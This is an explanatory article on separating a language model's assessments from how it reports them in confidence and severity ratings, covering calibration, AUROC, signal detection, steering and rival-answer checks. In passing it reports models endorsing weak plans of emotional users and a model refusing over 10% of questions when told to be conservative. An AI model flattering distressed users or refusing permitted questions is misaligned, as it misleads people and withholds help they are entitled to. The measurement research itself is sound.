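# Testing whether AI ratings of confidence and of scenario severity reflect the model's assessments

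## What a rating mixes: the assessment and the way it is reported

If asked, a language model will rate almost anything, including how sure it is of an answer, how dangerous a chemical spill was, or how content it is. Researchers and developers treat these ratings as measurements. Producing a rating involves two steps. The model in effect judges its answer or the spill (its *assessment*), then turns that judgement into a number on the given scale (*reporting*). A *reporting shift* is a change in ratings that comes from the reporting step alone. The term "assessment" is not a claim about whether the model is conscious.

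In an invented example, a researcher gives a model a set of short accident descriptions and asks it to rate the severity of each accident from 0 to 10. The mean rating is 5.8. The researcher then starts over, placing a frightening passage before the same descriptions, and the mean rises to 6.9. The same passage lowers the model's stated confidence in its answers to a batch of factual questions from 92 to 78 out of 100. Several explanations fit these numbers equally well, including the obvious one, that the model now judges the accidents to be worse and trusts its own answers less.

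The choice between them matters because people act on such ratings. Some systems let a model abstain when its confidence is low. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, adds that confidence can guide whether to defer to a human, look for more information or revise an earlier answer, and notes that for many deployed models the stated number is the only confidence measure an outsider can get. A system that abstains when confidence is below 80 would abstain on a typical question after the frightening passage. Whether that is sensible caution or a malfunction depends on whether the passage changed the model's assessment or the way the model reports it. Safety evaluators also use models to score how toxic a text is or how dangerous a damaged building has become. In Anthropic's welfare assessments, models rate their own sentiment on a numeric scale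 (Martorell and Bianchi, *Don't Ask*, 2026).

### What could have moved the numbers

The assessment itself may have changed. After reading about a fire, the model may give more weight to injuries that a description only hints at, in which case 6.9 accurately reports a harsher judgement. Context can have large effects even when it is irrelevant to the question. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) took nearly finished solutions to mathematics problems and asked the model Qwen3-32B how confident it was in them. The model gave the top confidence score to 62.0% of the solutions when it saw only the problem, and to 90.4% of the same solutions when about 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came first (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). The irrelevant text also made the model stop checking its work sooner, which suggests that the text affected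 more than the model's choice of a number.

Or the model may now give higher or lower numbers to everything. Human graders and models both differ in this tendency, called *strictness*. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimated the strictness of language models that rated texts on items such as insult and violence, and found a correlation of 0.52 between a model's strictness and a general index of its capability. The frightening passage could change a model's strictness, much as switching to a different model would. The model's ratings of the accidents would then change even though its assessment of them had not, and its ratings of burnt toast and late trains would change too.

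A model's reporting may also shift on only one subject. Training rewards replies that people approve of, and after a harrowing passage they may approve of a reply that sounds concerned about accidents and modest about the model's own knowledge. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) shows how hard it is to distinguish a shift in what a model reports from a change in its assessment. Six commercial models responded to invented users who had weak plans and too much confidence in them; one user had a side income of about US$75 a month and six months' savings. Only the emotion in the users' messages varied between conditions. Five of the six models were more likely to endorse the plan when the messages were emotional. They may have rated the plans more highly, or they may have gone along with a distressed user, and the endorsement would look the same in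 either case.

The question may also produce the state that the rating reports. A model that reads an accident description in passing does not need to work out how severe the accident was. The request for a number may prompt it to do so, and the passage may influence its assessment only then. In that case, the two conditions would not differ in this respect until the researcher asked. Martorell and Bianchi found that rating questions displace the internal states they ask about, which makes this possibility more plausible.

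### One equation, two unknowns

Let *s* stand for an accident and *c* for the context in which the model reads about it. The rating is then

r(s, c) = g(a(s, c), c) + e

where *a* is the assessment, *g* is the rule that turns an assessment into a number, and *e* is chance variation. The context enters twice, once through the assessment and once through the reporting rule, and the researcher observes only *r*.

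In the simplest version the reporting rule just adds a constant that depends on the context. Averaged over the accidents, the case then comes down to

6.9 − 5.8 = 1.1 = change in assessment + change in reporting

The 1.1 rise in the rating could come from a 1.1 rise in the assessment with no change in reporting, a 1.1 upward shift in reporting with no change in the assessment, or even a 0.5 fall in the assessment with a 1.6 upward shift in reporting. Testing more accidents and repeating the ratings more times would make the estimate of 1.1 more precise, but would not show how much of it comes from the assessment and how much from reporting.

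The fall in confidence shows that the model didn't simply give higher numbers to everything, but it doesn't show that either assessment changed. Suppose the passage moves every rating towards a point 73% of the way up its scale, leaving it at about 26% of its original distance from that point. Severity would then rise from 5.8 to 6.9 and confidence would fall from 92 to 78, even if both assessments stayed the same. This would also bunch the individual ratings together, so the researcher might detect it from their spread even though it can't be detected from the means. To work out how much of the 1.1-point rise in severity reflects a changed assessment, the researcher needs separate information about either the assessment or the way it is reported, such as facts that establish which accidents were worse, or a rating in the same format that the passage gives no reason to change.

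### The same problem in surveys

Survey researchers knew of this problem long before anyone put questions to language models. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz's 1999 article, *Self-Reports: How the Questions Shape the Answers*, reviews the thinking and communication behind people's reports of what they do and believe. Small changes in wording, format or context can change the results greatly. In one of the article's examples, 61.5% of a sample chose "To think for themselves" from a list as the most important preparation for a child's life, but only 4.6% gave an answer of that kind when they had no list. Changing the numbers on a rating scale also changes people's answers, and the same happens with models. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), changing only the scale moved models' normalised scores by about 0.10 on average and put roughly 20% of texts in a different category.

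Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1990), in *The Impact of Administration Mode on Response Effects in Survey Measurement*, break the answering of an opinion question into four steps. Respondents interpret the question, form a private judgement, fit it to the response options, and may edit the result to make it socially acceptable. The first two steps correspond to assessment and the last two to reporting. Context can affect any of these steps. When an interview asked about satisfaction with life before satisfaction with marriage, the two answers correlated at 0.32. With marriage first, the correlation was 0.67, because people then had their marriage in mind when they judged their lives, so the order of the questions changed the judgement itself.

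The way people report their views can also distort comparisons between groups. In American survey data, older respondents were less supportive of abortion for a married woman who wants no more children when that question came first. When a question about a serious birth defect came before it, the age difference disappeared, because the earlier question lowered support among younger respondents but didn't change it among older ones. Schwarz concludes in *Measurement* that a difference between age groups may be real, may come from how each group answers, or may combine both in unknown proportions. The gap between 5.8 and 6.9 could have the same three explanations.

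### How a researcher gets the number

One advantage of studying models rather than people is that a researcher can return a model to exactly the same starting point and ask again, as often as the budget allows, without earlier answers affecting later ones.

Where the rating question is placed can affect the rating. If it is asked within the ongoing conversation, earlier ratings stay in the context and the model may simply keep its numbers consistent with them. Martorell and Bianchi avoid this with what they call measurement replays. They take the conversation up to a given turn, add one question, record the number, and then continue the original conversation without the question or its answer. Kumaran likewise collects confidence in a separate step after the answer, before there is any sign that the model will later have to keep or withdraw that answer. Other researchers have the model write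 its answer and its confidence in a single reply.

The same change in a model's probabilities can look large or negligible depending on how the researcher turns them into a rating. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, so a request for a severity digit might yield 50% for 6, 30% for 7 and 20% for 8. The researcher can take the most likely digit, which is 6, let the model draw a digit at random according to those probabilities, or compute the weighted mean, 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.7. Suppose the frightening passage changes the probabilities to 40%, 45% and 15%. The most likely digit rises from 6 to 7, while the mean rises only from 6.7 to 6.75.

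Most of the evidence favours the mean. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) used models to judge which of two texts people would prefer, and the mean beat the likeliest token in 92 of 120 comparisons. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), which scored companies' climate disclosures, switched to the weighted average because a single sampled digit was too noisy. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses the same formula. Across 32,000 answers, Martorell and Bianchi found that the likeliest digit clustered on a few values, which hid much of the variation that the mean preserved.

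Many models write numbers one digit at a time, so 10 begins with the same token as 1. A scale from 0 to 9 avoids this confusion. Written reasoning before the rating also narrows the spread of the probabilities. When GPT-4o scored single texts on a scale from 0 to 1, Wang and colleagues found a typical spread of 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. The rating then follows from one line of argument, so the researcher needs repeated runs, each with fresh reasoning, to see how it might otherwise have come out. Where a provider withholds the probabilities, the average of repeated runs can also replace the mean calculated from them. Averaging reduces chance variation, the *e* in the equation, but doesn't remove any bias in the reporting rule.

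Instead of asking a model to state its confidence as a number (*verbal confidence*), researchers can read the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer (*token confidence*). Token confidence still depends on context. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Mean token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed. The chance that a correct answer scored above a wrong one rose from 0.568 to 0.757.

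### Activations, probes and steering

With access to a model's internals, researchers can look for the assessment before the model reports it as a number. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier or direction used to read a property from these activations. To build a probe for wellbeing, Martorell and Bianchi had each model answer neutral questions in a happy and in a sad manner, then took the difference between the average activations, adjusted for how much each activation varied. A working probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by *steering*, which means adding a direction to the activations to see how the output changes.

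In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) uses this method in an experiment close to the invented case. Qwen2.5-VL-7B marked photographs of earthquake-damaged buildings as safe, restricted or unsafe. Among 65 test buildings, it flagged only 10 of the 37 unsafe ones as unsafe (27.0%) and raised no false alarms. Zhou then derived a fear direction from frightening and neutral scenes that showed no structural damage. When this direction was added while the model worked, it flagged 28 of the 37 (75.7%), but also 10 of the 28 buildings that were not unsafe. When the direction was subtracted, it marked no buildings as unsafe. A happiness direction and a random one of the same size had no significant effect.

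Zhou analysed the verdicts with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well an observer tells unsafe buildings from the rest (*d′*) and how much evidence the observer needs before saying "unsafe" (the criterion, *c*). Fear lowered the criterion from 1.35 to −0.16, so the model called buildings unsafe on less evidence. It also made discrimination somewhat worse, reducing *d′* from 1.52 to 1.03.

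That may not be a reporting shift. The model first wrote a description of the damage and then gave a verdict, and steering it only during the description reproduced 94.4% of the effect. Much of the change therefore happened before the model chose a label. If fear makes every building seem more damaged by the same amount, *c* falls exactly as it would if the model saw the same damage and applied a laxer threshold, so *c* cannot separate a change in assessment from a change in reporting.

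None of this requires a view on whether language models are conscious. A researcher can check ratings against facts, such as whether one accident was worse than another or whether an answer is right. Martorell and Bianchi tested whether happiness ratings followed a probe while taking no position on whether models have experiences or moral status. A happiness rating that passed every such test would be a dependable readout of something in the model, but it would not show whether the model felt anything.

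## Confidence ratings tested against correct and incorrect answers

Before studying what changes a model's confidence ratings, a researcher can check them against an answer key, since each rated answer is either right or wrong. If the ratings carry information about correctness, right answers will tend to get higher ratings than wrong ones. Otherwise, the ratings may not depend on any assessment the model makes of its answers, and it makes little sense to ask whether a frightening passage changed that assessment.

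### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Of all the answers a model rates at 80, 80% should be right. To measure it, researchers usually sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more answers. The result is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE:

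ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

*Discrimination* is how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever their average level. Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that a plain correlation between confidence and accuracy is a poor measure of discrimination, because general habits in using the scale affect the correlation. The common choice is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means separation no better than chance.

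Confidence ratings can separate correct from incorrect answers and still be poorly calibrated, or be well calibrated without separating them. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who rates every correct answer 100% and every wrong answer 99%. These ratings separate the answers perfectly but are wildly overconfident. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulates the reverse case. Half of the simulated answers were correct, and a rater that gave 0.5 to all of them had a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.50, so nobody could use its ratings to decide which answers to trust.

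The simulation also included a rater whose ratings depended only on how hard each question was, not on the answer. It still reached an AUROC of 0.83, because easy questions get more right answers. A high AUROC therefore shows that the ratings track something correlated with correctness, which may be the difficulty of the question rather than the answer itself. Real models' ratings also seem to depend more on the question than on the answer. Kim and Kang gave open models ready-made answers and had them rate their confidence in each from 0 to 1. On average, the models rated the correct reference answer only 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. The two answers got the same rating in 46% of the pairs, and the wrong answer got the higher rating in 22%.

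### A worked example with 100 answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and uses only two confidence values.

| Confidence | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 60 | 15 | 80% |
| 85 | 10 | 15 | 40% |

Mean confidence is 92.5, well above the accuracy of 70%. With one bin for each confidence value, the calibration error is 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 45 = 22.5 points.

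AUROC compares each correct answer with each wrong one, which gives 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The correct answer has the higher rating (95 against 85) in 900 pairs, the ratings are equal in 1,050, and the wrong answer has the higher rating in 150. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (900 + 525) ÷ 2,100 = 0.679. The ratings therefore carry some information about correctness, but not much.

The researcher then asks for the ratings again after the frightening passage from the earlier example. The answers stay the same, but every rating drops by 15 points, so 95 becomes 80, 85 becomes 70, and mean confidence is now 77.5. Calibration looks much better, because the answers rated 80 are right 80% of the time and the calibration error falls to 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 points. AUROC is still 0.679, because subtracting 15 from every rating doesn't change their order.

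This pattern suggests a uniform shift in the ratings. If the passage had led the model to notice some of its mistakes, the ratings of wrong answers would have fallen further than those of right answers, and AUROC would have risen. The passage may have led the model to assess every answer as less likely to be right, or the model may have assessed the answers as before but reported lower confidence. AUROC can't distinguish these explanations because it depends only on the order of the ratings, which both preserve.

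Researchers who study human confidence want a measure of metacognitive ability that does not change when people simply choose to use higher or lower numbers, as Rahnev (2025) argues in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*. AUROC has this property, so it cannot help explain why the numbers are lower.

The improvement in calibration also doesn't show that the model assessed its answers more realistically. The model was overconfident by 22.5 points, so a 15-point drop in its ratings would have brought them closer to its accuracy whatever the cause. If it had answered 95 of the 100 questions correctly, the same drop would have widened the gap between mean confidence and accuracy from 2.5 points to 17.5.

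AUROC can also change when the model's assessments do not. Suppose the passage had raised every rating by 15 points instead. The scale stops at 100, so both groups of answers would be rated 100 and AUROC would fall to 0.5, even if the model's assessments still separated the answers as well as before. AUROC can fall when the reporting step gives different assessments the same number, and rise again when it stops doing so.

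### The criterion, and an attempt to move it alone

Signal detection theory, which Zhou used to analyse the verdicts on damaged buildings, can also describe the shift. The correct answers are the signal, and "confident" ratings are those that reach a cut-off on the confidence scale. With a cut-off of 90, the model in the example is confident about 60 of its 70 correct answers (a hit rate of 0.857) and 15 of its 30 wrong ones (a false-alarm rate of 0.5). On the normal curve, these rates correspond to z-scores of 1.07 and 0. Their difference, 1.07, is d′, which measures discrimination. The criterion *c* is minus their average, −0.53, and the negative sign means that the model gives high confidence readily.

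After the 15-point drop, no rating reaches 90, so a system that abstains below 90 would always abstain. Lowering the cut-off to 75 gives the same d′ and *c* as before the drop. The shift changes how readily the model gives a rating of 90, but not how well its ratings separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

In experiments on people, changing the rewards for different responses shifts the criterion without changing discrimination. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether changing the temperature has the same effect on language models. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. The study measured confidence as token confidence averaged over the length of the answer, not as a number the models stated.

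For Llama-3-8B-Base on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved both the criterion, from −2.51 to −1.43, and AUROC, from 0.751 to 0.857. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. The criterion and AUROC probably both moved because a higher temperature changes the answers themselves, so the ratings at the two temperatures refer to different sets of answers. Instructions also failed to move the criterion alone. When Cacioli told the models to be conservative, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused to answer 10.6% of the questions, and discrimination got worse.

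To test how a passage affects a model's confidence, a researcher should collect the model's answers first, then ask it to rate those same answers with and without the passage. Otherwise the passage can change the answers, and a change in the ratings may correctly reflect the different answers.

The automatic scoring of answers needs checking too. Cacioli's scorer missed about 30% of the correct answers, often because the model had put the right name inside a longer sentence. In the first paper, Cacioli expected this to lower discrimination evenly in all conditions, but the effect turned out to depend on the model. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) compared the scorer with 1,200 human judgements and found that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

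That study added a fourth model, rescored the answers, and measured the share of uncertainty about correctness that the confidence values remove. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, that share changed substantially for Llama-3-8B-Base but hardly changed for the other three models. The two results don't flatly contradict each other, because this study covers a narrower temperature range than the first analysis and uses a different measure. But the effect of temperature on discrimination now looks less general than it first did in the 168,000 trials.

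Cacioli had earlier reported a perfect inverse ranking across the four models, in which the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. Rescoring also changed this result. With the corrected labels, the ranking was no longer perfectly inverse, and the rank correlation was −0.80 for one dataset and zero for the other. Mistral, the wordiest model, fell from first to third in how informative its confidence was.

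### Allowing for how well the model does the task

AUROC can also rise because a model has stopped making its worst mistakes. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), Cacioli collected stated confidence from 33 models, each answering up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. AUROC ranged from 0.498 (about chance) for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6.

AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771 between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, and from 0.708 to 0.798 between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, but for different reasons. Cacioli looked at the questions that the older model of each pair had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. Gemma 4 corrected 82.6% of these errors, and its confidence in the answers that were still wrong was only 2.7 points lower. Opus 4.5 corrected just 35%, but its confidence in the answers that were still wrong was 7.9 points lower.

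In 2012 the psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced a measure that takes performance into account. It is designed for experiments in which a person chooses between two options, such as whether a faint light appeared or not, and then rates their confidence in the choice. The d′ of the choice determines how much information is available for the rating. *Meta-d′* is the d′ that an ideal observer, who uses all the available information, would have needed to produce the person's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives the *M-ratio*. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.2, the M-ratio is 0.6, which means the rating did not reflect some of the information behind the choice. An M-ratio of 1 means that no information was lost, and the ratio can exceed 1 if more information arrives after the choice.

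Servajean and Servajean measured M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 in three two-choice tasks, including judging whether a sentence is positive or negative and whether someone has deleted a "the" from it. Each model did 10,000 or 20,000 trials per task. All the M-ratios fell between 0.5 and 1. In the deletion task, GPT-5 was clearly better than DeepSeek at detecting deletions, with a d′ 126% larger, but the difference between their M-ratios was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 was also better at judging its own answers.

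Open questions such as "Who wrote this novel?" offer no choice between two options, so they provide no d′ to divide meta-d′ by. Some language-model papers compute an M-ratio for them anyway. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes one such use, with four models on TriviaQA. An earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* did the same, and Cacioli later explained why the method fails. If correctness replaces the two options, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. The small remaining differences mostly reflect whether confidence varies more among right answers or among wrong ones.

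A reader who sees an M-ratio should therefore check that the task had two options. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) avoids the problem by asking the model for a yes-or-no confidence judgement and computing an ordinary d′ from the hits and false alarms, as in the 100-answer example. Both measures are designed to ignore a general tendency to rate high or low, so even a proper M-ratio is no better than AUROC at detecting a uniform shift in the ratings.

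### Ratings that follow a habit

Some ratings carry no information because the model responds much the same way to everything. Personality questionnaires contain scales that detect people who tick "true" for every item, so a psychologist can catch this before interpreting the other results. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, built a similar screen for models. Twenty models answered 452 two-option questions and then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. The screen rejects a model's confidence signal as invalid if the model keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers or withdraws at least half of its correct ones, provided there are enough cases to be sure. It also rejects the signal if the model keeps wrong answers more often than correct ones. A signal passes only if it measurably tracks correctness.

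Fifteen of the 20 models passed. DeepSeek-R1 failed because it withdrew 95% of its correct answers, and the other four fell between passing and failing. Two of those four, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking, kept 23 of 24 and 26 of 27 wrong answers. Both rates are above the limit, but the screen requires at least 35 errors to confirm that a model keeps too many wrong answers. This is a practical problem with accurate models, which may not make 35 errors in several hundred questions. The verdicts were also unstable. When Cacioli repeatedly screened random halves of the questions, only six models got their original verdict at least 90% of the time.

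Ratings from 0 to 100 suggest that a model that keeps every answer can still distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking reached AUROCs of 0.769, 0.765 and 0.745 with these ratings, well above the average model. Three Gemma 3 models showed the opposite pattern, passing the keep-or-withdraw screen but reaching AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 with their ratings. Across all 20 models, performance on the screen was unrelated to performance on the ratings, with a rank correlation of −0.07.

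The two formats were tested with different questions, which may explain some of the disagreement. Asking for both kinds of rating on the same answers would show whether the format also matters. Until then, a pass or a fail applies only to the format and questions tested. DeepSeek-R1 also made only six errors on the 452 items, too few to show whether its withdrawals were related to the correctness of its answers.

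The result also depends on the cut-off. The median model rated 91% of its MMLU answers at 90 or above, part of a wider tendency to use only a few numbers. If a rating of 50 or more counts as confident, 24 of the 33 models fail the screen because nearly all their wrong answers count as confident too. With a cut-off of 90 or 95, 28 or 29 of the 33 pass. Ratings can therefore rank answers fairly well even when a threshold in the middle of the scale is useless.

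Sometimes a pattern in the confidence ratings comes from the test software rather than the model. DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 71 times in a part of the test that Cacioli has since dropped from the main analysis. The program recorded these refusals as confident wrong answers, which made R1 appear more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. In the MMLU data, the program filled in a confidence of 50 whenever it could not find a number in the reply, which happened for 980 of the 1,500 answers from GPT-oss-120B. The model's AUROC was 0.530 with those values included and 0.800 on the answers where it stated a confidence.

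### Comparing stated confidence with the model's probabilities

The probability a model assigns to its own answer seems to be a more direct measure of its confidence than an answer key, which only shows whether the answer was right. If a passage lowers the model's stated confidence but doesn't change that probability, it becomes more plausible that the passage changed how the model reports its confidence rather than the confidence itself.

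Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight tasks with fixed answer options. Each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared this rating with the probability the model had given to that option. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135. Models trained to follow instructions stated higher confidence than their base models and were less well calibrated, with a mean error of 0.287 against 0.191.

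Changes to the prompt mostly affected how the stated numbers were distributed. Criticism, approval and irrelevant text all raised stated confidence and weakened its link with the models' internal probabilities. When the examples in a prompt all had the same confidence score, the models' own ratings bunched together. Asking a model to base its rating on its internal probabilities made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" because the reporting step turns many different internal states into the same few numbers.

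The effect of criticism and approval looks much like a shift in reporting rather than in assessment, but this conclusion depends on treating the model's probability as its assessment. Zhang and colleagues warn against taking that probability for the model's true uncertainty. In many instruction-tuned models, it is also so close to 1 that it has little variation for the ratings to match.

Token confidence also depends on the text before the answer, so the choice of that text can change the result of a comparison with stated ratings. Across 20 combinations of five models and four datasets, Kim and Kang found that stated ratings had a mean AUROC of 0.702. The figures given earlier for token confidence were 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. A researcher who used the bare question would conclude that stated ratings distinguish correct from incorrect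 answers better than token confidence does, while one who used the original prompt would conclude the reverse.

This choice reversed which method performed better, by more than chance could explain, in eight of the 20 combinations, and also in eight when performance was measured by calibration error. The instruction accounted for most of the difference. Asking for only a short answer was enough to eliminate the average advantage of the stated ratings. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed a similar shift.

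If a model states a confidence of 90 and one reading of its token confidence is 60, the gap alone is not evidence that the model misreported its assessment. A researcher needs to see the same gap in the prompt where the system uses the confidence. The problem is smaller when the model only picks a lettered option. In that format, Kim and Kang found that the choice of context moved the AUROC comparison by 0.043 on average and never changed which measure scored higher. The eight main tasks of Zhang and colleagues also had fixed options, so this objection applies less to their result.

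### Rival answers that cannot all be likely

Only one of several rival answers to the same question can be true, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. Ratings of answers to unrelated questions don't limit one another, and a model can be 90% sure of each of a hundred such answers without contradicting itself.

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) describes a way to test confidence ratings without knowing the correct answer. It imagines a model that knows nothing about a person called Kang Ji-hwan. The model gives 60% confidence to the claim that Kang was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that Kang was born in 1990. These ratings are inconsistent because Kang can't have been born in both years, so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%.

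Their method, DINCO, has the model produce an answer and several rivals to it, and then rate each one in a separate request. The separation is important. If the model saw all the candidates together, it could make the numbers add up to 100 by simple arithmetic. The adjusted confidence is then

adjusted confidence = stated confidence ÷ total confidence in the answer and its rivals

with no adjustment if the total is below 1. In the example, 60% becomes 60 ÷ 120 = 50%, and if five different birth years had each received 60%, it would become 20%. "1990" and "the year 1990" are not rivals, though, and counting both would inflate the total. A second model therefore judges which claims contradict or repeat one another, and the method gives less weight to those that overlap. The complete version of DINCO averages the adjusted figure with the share of repeated attempts that produced the same answer.

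In this experiment, "confidence" was the probability the model gave to "yes" when researchers asked it whether an answer was correct. On 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's total confidence was higher on average for the questions it got wrong, which fits the idea that a model accepts too many claims about things it knows little about. Dividing confidence by the total cut the calibration error from 0.240 to 0.171 and raised AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853. With the repeated attempts included, the calibration error was 0.097 and AUROC was 0.879.

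The benefit was smaller with written numbers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested GPT-4.1 on a harder set of factual questions and compared the division step with asking for several guesses and their probabilities at once. Calibration error was lower with the division step (0.213 against 0.338), but AUROC was also slightly lower (0.607 against 0.632). The division step brought the confidence ratings down to a more reasonable level but did not improve how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

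If a model's confidence ratings for rival claims total more than 100%, its assessments may be incoherent, or the ratings may misreport them. Wang and Stengel-Eskin blame what they call suggestibility, meaning that seeing a claim makes the model readier to accept it. The model could be treating the claim as evidence, in which case each 60% rating accurately reports an assessment that the question helped to create. Or the model could be agreeing out of habit. The correction does not depend on which explanation is right. It assumes that the underlying confidences add up to 100% and that the same factor inflates the ratings for all the rival claims, and neither assumption is easy to check.

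Ratings of rival claims can also help show whether the frightening passage changed the model's view or only how it reports its confidence, which AUROC does not show. Suppose a model gives 70 to the claim that a certain bridge opened before 1900, and 30 to the claim that it opened in 1900 or later. If the passage changed the model's view of the bridge, one rating should rise as the other falls, perhaps to 55 and 45. If both drop by 15 points, to 55 and 15, they add up to only 70, which no coherent change of view can produce. That would suggest a change in reporting, although the passage might instead have made the model more sceptical of any claim put in front of it. The comparison works only if the two ratings add up to about 100 without the passage, so it is best suited to questions the model knows something about.

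## Severity ratings tested against scenarios whose order is known

Researchers can check a model's confidence against an answer key, but no record shows that a chemical spill deserves a 6 out of 10. To test severity ratings, they need cases where they know, for example, that one accident is worse than another, that a fire killed four people, or that clinicians gave a patient's drawing 2 points out of 5. Such facts usually let researchers check whether a model ranks cases in the right order. Researchers less often know what rating a case should get, which matters for a system that raises an alarm at 7.

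### Scenarios that differ in one fact

The simplest test is to change one number in a description and keep the rest of the text the same. For example, a gas leak might injure one person, ten people or a hundred. More injuries make the leak worse, so the ratings should rise with the number injured, as 3, 5 and 7 do. If the model rates all three versions 6, it fails the test, and there would be little point in asking why such ratings later changed.

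The facts of the scenarios establish only their order of severity. They don't make 7 the right rating for a hundred injuries, or make the step from one to ten injuries equal to the step from ten to a hundred. If a frightening passage raises ratings of 3, 5 and 7 to 4, 6 and 8, their order stays the same, so checking the order can't explain the rise, just as AUROC can't explain a uniform drop in confidence.

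Sums of money offer a known order with many more steps. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). These are ratings of feeling, not of severity, but losing £10 is plainly worse than losing £1. For gains and losses separately, they fitted the curve

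rating = β × amount^ρ

where β is the size of the rating for £1 and ρ describes the curvature. With ρ at 1, the rating grows in proportion to the amount. With ρ near 0, it hardly grows at all.

When each amount came in a separate request, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37 for the nine models with chat training. Two of these models also rated all the amounts together in one request, which raised their ρ to between 0.87 and 0.98. For Kimi K2.5, the fitted curves put a £1 gain at 18.4 and a £10 gain at about 29, less than 60% higher, when the model rated the amounts separately. When it rated them together, the figures were 4.6 and about 42, which is about nine times as high.

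Marks and Vollberg think that models construct a valuation when asked for one, and construct it differently when they can compare amounts. The reporting step could also produce this result, because a model that sees the whole list can spread its numbers over the scale. In a third condition, the models rated one amount at a time but could see their earlier ratings, and ρ fell between its values in the other two conditions, at 0.34 to 0.56. Comparison therefore seems to matter even when the model doesn't answer with a list.

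The scale's upper and lower limits may also contribute to the curves. Gemini 3 Flash gave gains of £2 or less about 76% of the maximum rating on average, and gains of £6 or more nearly 100%, so it could barely rate larger sums any higher. Marks and Vollberg mention unbounded scales only as an extension for future work, so the size of this effect is unknown. But the limits alone don't produce a curve, since the same scale gave nearly straight lines when the models saw all the amounts.

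A two-point gap between the severity ratings of two accidents does not always represent the same difference in severity. A frightening passage that describes other disasters could change the gaps just by giving the model other events to compare the accidents with.

### Forced choices between pairs

A researcher can avoid rating scales by showing a model two scenarios and asking which is worse. A habit of giving high numbers can't affect the answer. But the choice doesn't show how severe the model considers either scenario. A model that says an explosion is worse than a derailment may regard both as catastrophes or both as minor. And if the frightening passage made every accident seem worse by the same amount, the model's choices would stay the same.

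A model's choices put scenarios in order only if the choices are *transitive*. This means that if the model judges A worse than B, and B worse than C, it also judges A worse than C. Otherwise, no set of severity values for the three scenarios can reproduce the choices.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested transitivity in five models. They used one-sentence descriptions of moral violations, each breaking one of seven principles, such as physical care, fairness or loyalty. They assembled six groups of seven violations, from grave to mild according to human ratings, and presented all 21 pairs in each group in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They took each choice from the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the first token of its reply.

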